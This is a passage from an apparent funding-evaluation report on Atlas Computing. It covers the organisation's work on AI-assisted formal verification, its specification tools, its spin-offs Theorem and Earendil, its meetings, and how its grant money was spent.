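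Specifications are one remaining obstacle, and the mathematical foundations for proofs are another. Before anyone can prove anything about a program, someone has to define mathematically what each instruction in its language does. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that the old business language COBOL lacks the necessary tools, and that the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified because the theory for programs running at the same time is inadequate. Proofs now take much less effort for software that already has these foundations, but a lot of critical software still lacks them.

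General models therefore increasingly do two of the four jobs on Atlas's list, writing programs and proving them correct, without Atlas's help. The other two, which concern specifications, remain more valuable. Ammann's 2025 reply cites Atlas's research agenda for this kind of work, including software that infers specifications from old code, although Miyazono had commented on a draft. AI can also help with specifications, for instance by searching for surprising behaviour that a specification would allow. Given the faulty sorting specification, such a tool might show the user that 3, 1, 3 could become 1, 3. The user would still have to notice the missing 3 and recognise it as an error.

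## What did Atlas produce?

Atlas Computing produced a public plan for AI tools that would make formal verification cheaper, early work on some of those tools, several expert meetings and two spin-offs. It doesn't seem to have met any of its four main goals for 2024. Miyazono had set these in February, in the same message that mentioned SFF's advance:

- hold a 200-person conference on AI architectures with provable safety properties
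- persuade at least one government official to help train more researchers in AI and formal verification
- persuade the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to treat provable safety as an important approach
- find funding and a leader for the toxicity-forecasting competition

There is no sign of a 200-person conference that year. Atlas helped run a small workshop on scaling proofs in Berkeley in December, and about 40 people came to its meeting on guaranteed-safe AI the following March. It also planned a workshop in Ottawa for the spring of 2025, alongside the software-engineering conference ICSE, but Miyazono postponed it to organise "something bigger".

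Atlas had contacts in government. By February 2024, Miyazono had found people at DARPA, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security who supported using AI to scale formal verification. Daniel Windham went to a NIST meeting that July. But in his updates to supporters, Miyazono didn't describe any change at NIST or name an official who went on to expand training.

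The toxicity competition was already "on the back burner" in February. In April, Miyazono expected to speak about it at a biotechnology conference, but later updates don't mention it. Atlas therefore seems to have dropped the half of its plan that dealt with physical systems.

The February goals are an imperfect measure of what Atlas produced, because it revised its annual objectives in April and again by July. The February goals also leave out its software work, which soon became its main activity.

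### The report with the Topos Institute

In April 2024 Atlas was finalising a contract with the Topos Institute for a roadmap to make formal methods much cheaper and easier to use. Atlas expected a list of projects in May and quietly released the report in July. The podcaster Michael Garfield gives its title as *A Toolchain for AI-Assisted Code Specification, Synthesis and Verification* in *Design for Provably Safe AI with Evan Miyazono*. Atlas put the report on its website, and Miyazono thanked SFF and Protocol Labs for funding. Of Atlas's outputs, this report has the most direct link to SFF's money.

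Shaowei Lin, then a researcher at Topos, worked on the report with Atlas. According to Lin's summary in *Safety by Shared Synthesis* (2024), the report repeated Atlas's argument about cost and defence and claimed that AI could make verification widespread "in years not decades".

Atlas Computing supported the same argument with two findings about AI coding assistants. In one experiment, GitHub's Copilot cut the time people needed for a programming project by 55%. In a 2022 study, people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one. If both effects hold generally, people will produce more code with more security flaws, unless checking code also becomes easier. Both findings concern much weaker models than today's, so they are poor evidence about how secure AI-written code is now.

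A toolchain is a set of programs in which each uses the previous one's output. In its launch post that April, Atlas Computing had sketched the order of the four jobs. AI drafts a specification from a plain-language description or an existing program, and it writes the program and its proof only after people have checked the draft.

Starting from an existing program is useful when nobody remembers exactly what the software was supposed to do. But a tool that infers the specification from the program's behaviour may turn an old bug into a requirement, and the human reviewers in the middle of the chain have to catch such mistakes.

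The chain would also change how people maintain software. Developers would maintain the specification and replace the code when needed. For example, if a library that a program depends on changed, they could keep the specification and have the tools generate a new program and proof.

In *AI-assisted coding*, Lin also argued for writing the programs by "correct by construction" synthesis, in which the program and the reasons it is correct are developed together. Normally, a language model produces code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and someone looks for a proof afterwards.

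The specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list requires that the output be in the list and that no number in the list exceed it. If the list has one number, the program returns that number, which meets both requirements. If the list is longer, the program first finds m, the largest of the numbers after the first. It then returns the first number if that is greater than m, and otherwise returns m. Either way, the output is in the list and nothing exceeds it. Checking these cases proves that the whole program meets its specification.

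The construction gets stuck on an empty list, because the list contains no number to return. The user has to either exclude empty lists or decide what the program should do with them. Trying to build the program can therefore expose a gap in the specification, which is a good reason to develop the specification, program and proof together. Lin calls this collaborative process "shared synthesis".

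The choice of method matters less than it seemed to in 2024, because general-purpose models have become good at repairing proofs that fail. According to Lean (2026), the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify the borrow checker that controls how programs in the Move programming language share data. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, and produced 39,000 lines of formal mathematics. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.

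Outsiders showed some interest in the roadmap. In *July 2024 welcome edition*, a newsletter on guaranteed-safe AI, Quinn Dougherty (2024) complained that the field's position papers lacked next steps. Dougherty wanted such steps, ideally with estimates of how many people each would need, and thanked Atlas for working on this. Dougherty was responding to a talk by Miyazono and had not yet seen the finished report. The investment firm Compound also includes Atlas's work in the reading list of *Formal Verification at Scale*. Neither source shows that anyone outside the partnership built a tool from the roadmap.

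### Prototypes and the specification editor

Atlas signed a second contract with Topos so that Windham and Lin could build prototypes during the rest of 2024. It also hired a product lead, Bogdan Stanciu, to find out what users needed. By October, Atlas had four staff.

That month Miyazono announced that the first prototype would be InterAgent, which would test whether software developers could easily write and debug specifications with AI's help. It would start with Aeneas, an existing tool that translates Rust programs into languages such as Lean and Coq. Rust programs often change data in place, so a proof has to track the data's value at each moment. The translated version behaves more like a mathematical function, with inputs and an output, and users can attach specifications to it.

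Specifications were the right place to start, but Miyazono's five later updates, which run to February 2026, don't include the results of the InterAgent test.

The work continued in a different form with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, which first paid Atlas in February 2025. In *Evan Miyazono*, Schmidt Sciences describes the project as an AI tool for generating, reviewing and validating formal specifications for code. Miyazono and Windham led it. The funder's description confirms, independently of Atlas's updates, that the project existed, but it describes what Atlas would build and gives no results.

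Atlas began with written descriptions of cryptography, a sensible choice because cryptographic standards are unusually precise and often include sample inputs and outputs. If a formal version of a standard gives the wrong output for a sample, it must contain a mistake. Passing every sample doesn't prove the formal version correct, but most software has no comparable reference to check against. Miyazono hoped to use the same method later for policies unrelated to software.

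By April 2025 the project had become the "Formal Spec IDE", an editor for specifications. Lin came back part-time after leaving Topos, and Alexandre Rademaker, a formal-methods researcher, also joined part-time. Atlas and the Beneficial AI Foundation agreed that Atlas would produce and validate specifications and the foundation would prove that code met them. Atlas posted monthly progress reports for Schmidt Sciences and shared work on GitHub. The Beneficial AI Foundation is the closest thing to an outside user, but there is no public sign that it came to rely on the editor, or that anyone measured whether the editor led to better specifications.

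### Theorem and Earendil

Atlas hired Jason Gross, a specialist in verified cryptography, for the ten months of the specification grant, but he left early. In April 2025 Miyazono wrote that Atlas had "spun out" Gross to pursue ambitious projects in autoformalisation, the use of AI to turn informal statements into formal ones. Miyazono didn't name the new venture, but it was almost certainly Theorem. Y Combinator's page *Theorem* lists Gross and Rajashree Agrawal as the company's founders and 2025 as its founding year.

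Theorem has produced more results than any of Atlas's own software projects. According to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*, Theorem raised $6 million from investors including Blake Borgeson, who also helped fund SFF's FlexHEG round. In one test, its system translated 1,276 problems from Rocq (formerly Coq) into Lean and proved that each translation was equivalent to the original. Theorem estimates that this would have taken people about 2.7 years of work.

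A customer also brought Theorem a 1,500-page specification and an old program that kept crashing. Theorem condensed the specification into a few hundred lines that a computer could run, and its system wrote 16,000 lines of new code. The new program handled data 100 times as fast, and the customer put it into use without reading the code. This account comes from Theorem, which does not name the customer. The work it describes is very close to what Atlas proposed in 2024.

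Atlas can claim only a little of the credit. Gross was with Atlas for a few months at most, and had already worked on verified code that now protects much of the web's traffic. Dougherty's July 2024 newsletter also covers a paper by Gross and colleagues on proving how accurate an AI model is, so Gross was combining AI and proofs well before joining. VentureBeat doesn't mention Atlas. Atlas may have helped Gross decide to start a company, or may only have employed Gross in the meantime.

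The case for Atlas's influence is stronger with Earendil. In July 2024, Atlas brought in Mehmet Sencan for three months to prototype hardware that could govern how people use AI chips. Miyazono compared the idea to international inspections of nuclear material. By October, Sencan was likely to leave Atlas once there was funding, and by March 2025 Atlas was spinning the work out as Earendil with money from SFF's FlexHEG round. Miyazono stayed on as a senior adviser.

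Atlas paid for the early work and a new organisation took it over, as Atlas had always intended for successful projects. But the new organisation's main known funding came through SFF, so that funding is weaker evidence of outside confidence than Theorem's investment. Earendil planned to write technical designs and develop manufacturing processes for "security layers", but Miyazono's updates don't describe a finished device.

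### Meetings and a shared library

The best-documented meeting is the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit, which took place in San Francisco on 8 and 9 March 2025. Miyazono organised it with Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber of the Future of Life Foundation. The speakers included Dalrymple, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Beneficial AI Foundation sponsored the summit and the research organisation FutureHouse hosted it, so SFF's money probably paid for little beyond Miyazono's time.

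The speaker list shows that Atlas could bring together the leaders of its field. But most of the speakers had helped write the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, so the summit is weak evidence that Atlas was persuading new people. Miyazono reported "a few small wins" and hoped for a large collaboration, but named neither.

FMxAI, a meeting on formal methods and AI, was meant for a wider group. Atlas scheduled the first one for October 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Miyazono wrote afterwards that 70% of survey respondents would attend again and highly recommend the event to colleagues. This is encouraging, but Miyazono didn't say how many people came or how many responded. Atlas later opened an Open Collective account to reimburse expenses for another FMxAI event in June 2026. The account shows that Atlas was preparing the event, but it doesn't show whether the event went ahead.

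Rademaker's work as technical lead of CSLib may last longer. CSLib is a library meant to express the concepts of an undergraduate computer-science course in Lean, so that people who want to verify a program don't have to define basic ideas from scratch. The project is much bigger than Atlas. Its steering committee includes Clark Barrett of Stanford and Amazon, and its intended users include teachers, researchers and people verifying software with AI.

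In February 2026, Miyazono reported that Rademaker had launched CSLib's website and a project to formalise an arithmetic library from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The library handles "bignums", whole numbers too large for a processor to store in one piece. Cryptography uses numbers several times longer than the 64 binary digits a typical processor works with at once, so software splits each number into blocks and carries from one to the next, as people do with decimal digits on paper.

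The specification for addition is short. If x and y each fill k blocks, the k-block result z and the final carry c (either 0 or 1) must satisfy

z + c × 2⁶⁴ᵏ = x + y.

Writing fast code that always satisfies this is harder. For example, a block passes on an incoming carry only if its own two parts add up to exactly 2⁶⁴ − 1. With random inputs, this happens in a given block about once in 18 billion billion tries. A program that got this case wrong could pass years of random testing, but nobody could prove that it met the specification.

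Amazon first gave Atlas money in the same month. The gift could have been for the arithmetic project or for the June meeting, which Atlas was also preparing, but Open Collective doesn't list the gift's purpose.

### What did SFF's money pay for?

SFF gave general support, so Atlas could spend the money on anything within its mission, and its public accounts don't match donors to projects. Open Collective's list of leading donors includes four that first gave in 2024. Their gifts total $1,241,000, and about 65% of that came from the account that probably carried SFF's money. This is a rough estimate of SFF's share for 2024, which could be higher or lower because some of the gifts may have arrived later.

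SFF therefore probably paid for much of Atlas's work in 2024: the salaries of its small team, the Topos report and prototypes, and the hardware project that became Earendil. Protocol Labs also supported the report, and money from either funder could have gone to any of Atlas's other work.

SFF deserves less credit for the later work. Schmidt Sciences paid for the specification project, and Atlas hired Gross for it. The FMxAI meetings and Rademaker's work on CSLib came after several other donors had begun funding Atlas. SFF's money had kept Atlas going long enough to win those later grants, and some of it may still have been left, but it was no longer the obvious source of funding for any particular project.

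### The new strategy

In August 2025, Atlas Computing announced plans to make it easier for specialists to work on neglected problems with powerful AI. It would list the problems, possible solutions and the skills each one needed, then help a few suitable people get started. A solution could be a company, a nonprofit, a government policy or a project inside an AI laboratory.

Miyazono also became a research fellow at Convergent Research, which helps start "focused research organisations", teams formed to solve one technical problem too large for a typical academic group. Miyazono thought formal verification and hardware governance made more sense at that scale and planned to do much of that work through Convergent. Those two subjects had taken up much of Miyazono's time at Atlas, so Atlas needed a new focus. It hired Tzu Kit Chan as chief of staff, and Chan helped develop the strategy.

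The change was less abrupt than it looks, because Atlas had planned at its launch to hand successful projects to separate teams and then look for new ones. It had already done something like this with Earendil. But it moved on from the verification tools before showing that they had many users, and it widened its focus far beyond guaranteed-safe AI.

Atlas Computing's job description *Field Strategist* shows how the new approach would work. Atlas wanted to hire three to seven people, mainly to work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and threats to reliable public information. Within six months, each would write at least two proposals for new organisations, pitch one to potential founders and introduce a founder to funders. Leading experts had to confirm that each proposed solution was plausible, and decision-makers had to confirm that it was good enough to change what they did. Requiring both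 is a sensible precaution, because Atlas's earlier work had attracted more interest from experts than from users.

The posts paid $140,000 to about $200,000, so the salaries alone would cost $420,000 to $1.4 million a year. Atlas could not have hired the team with the money it had left in the spring of 2026, but the amount SFF recommended that year would cover the largest team's salaries for almost two years.

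Atlas had also gained its own charity status by August 2025. By late 2026 it had a plan and the prospect of much more money, but there was no public sign that it had filled the posts or started an organisation under the new strategy.
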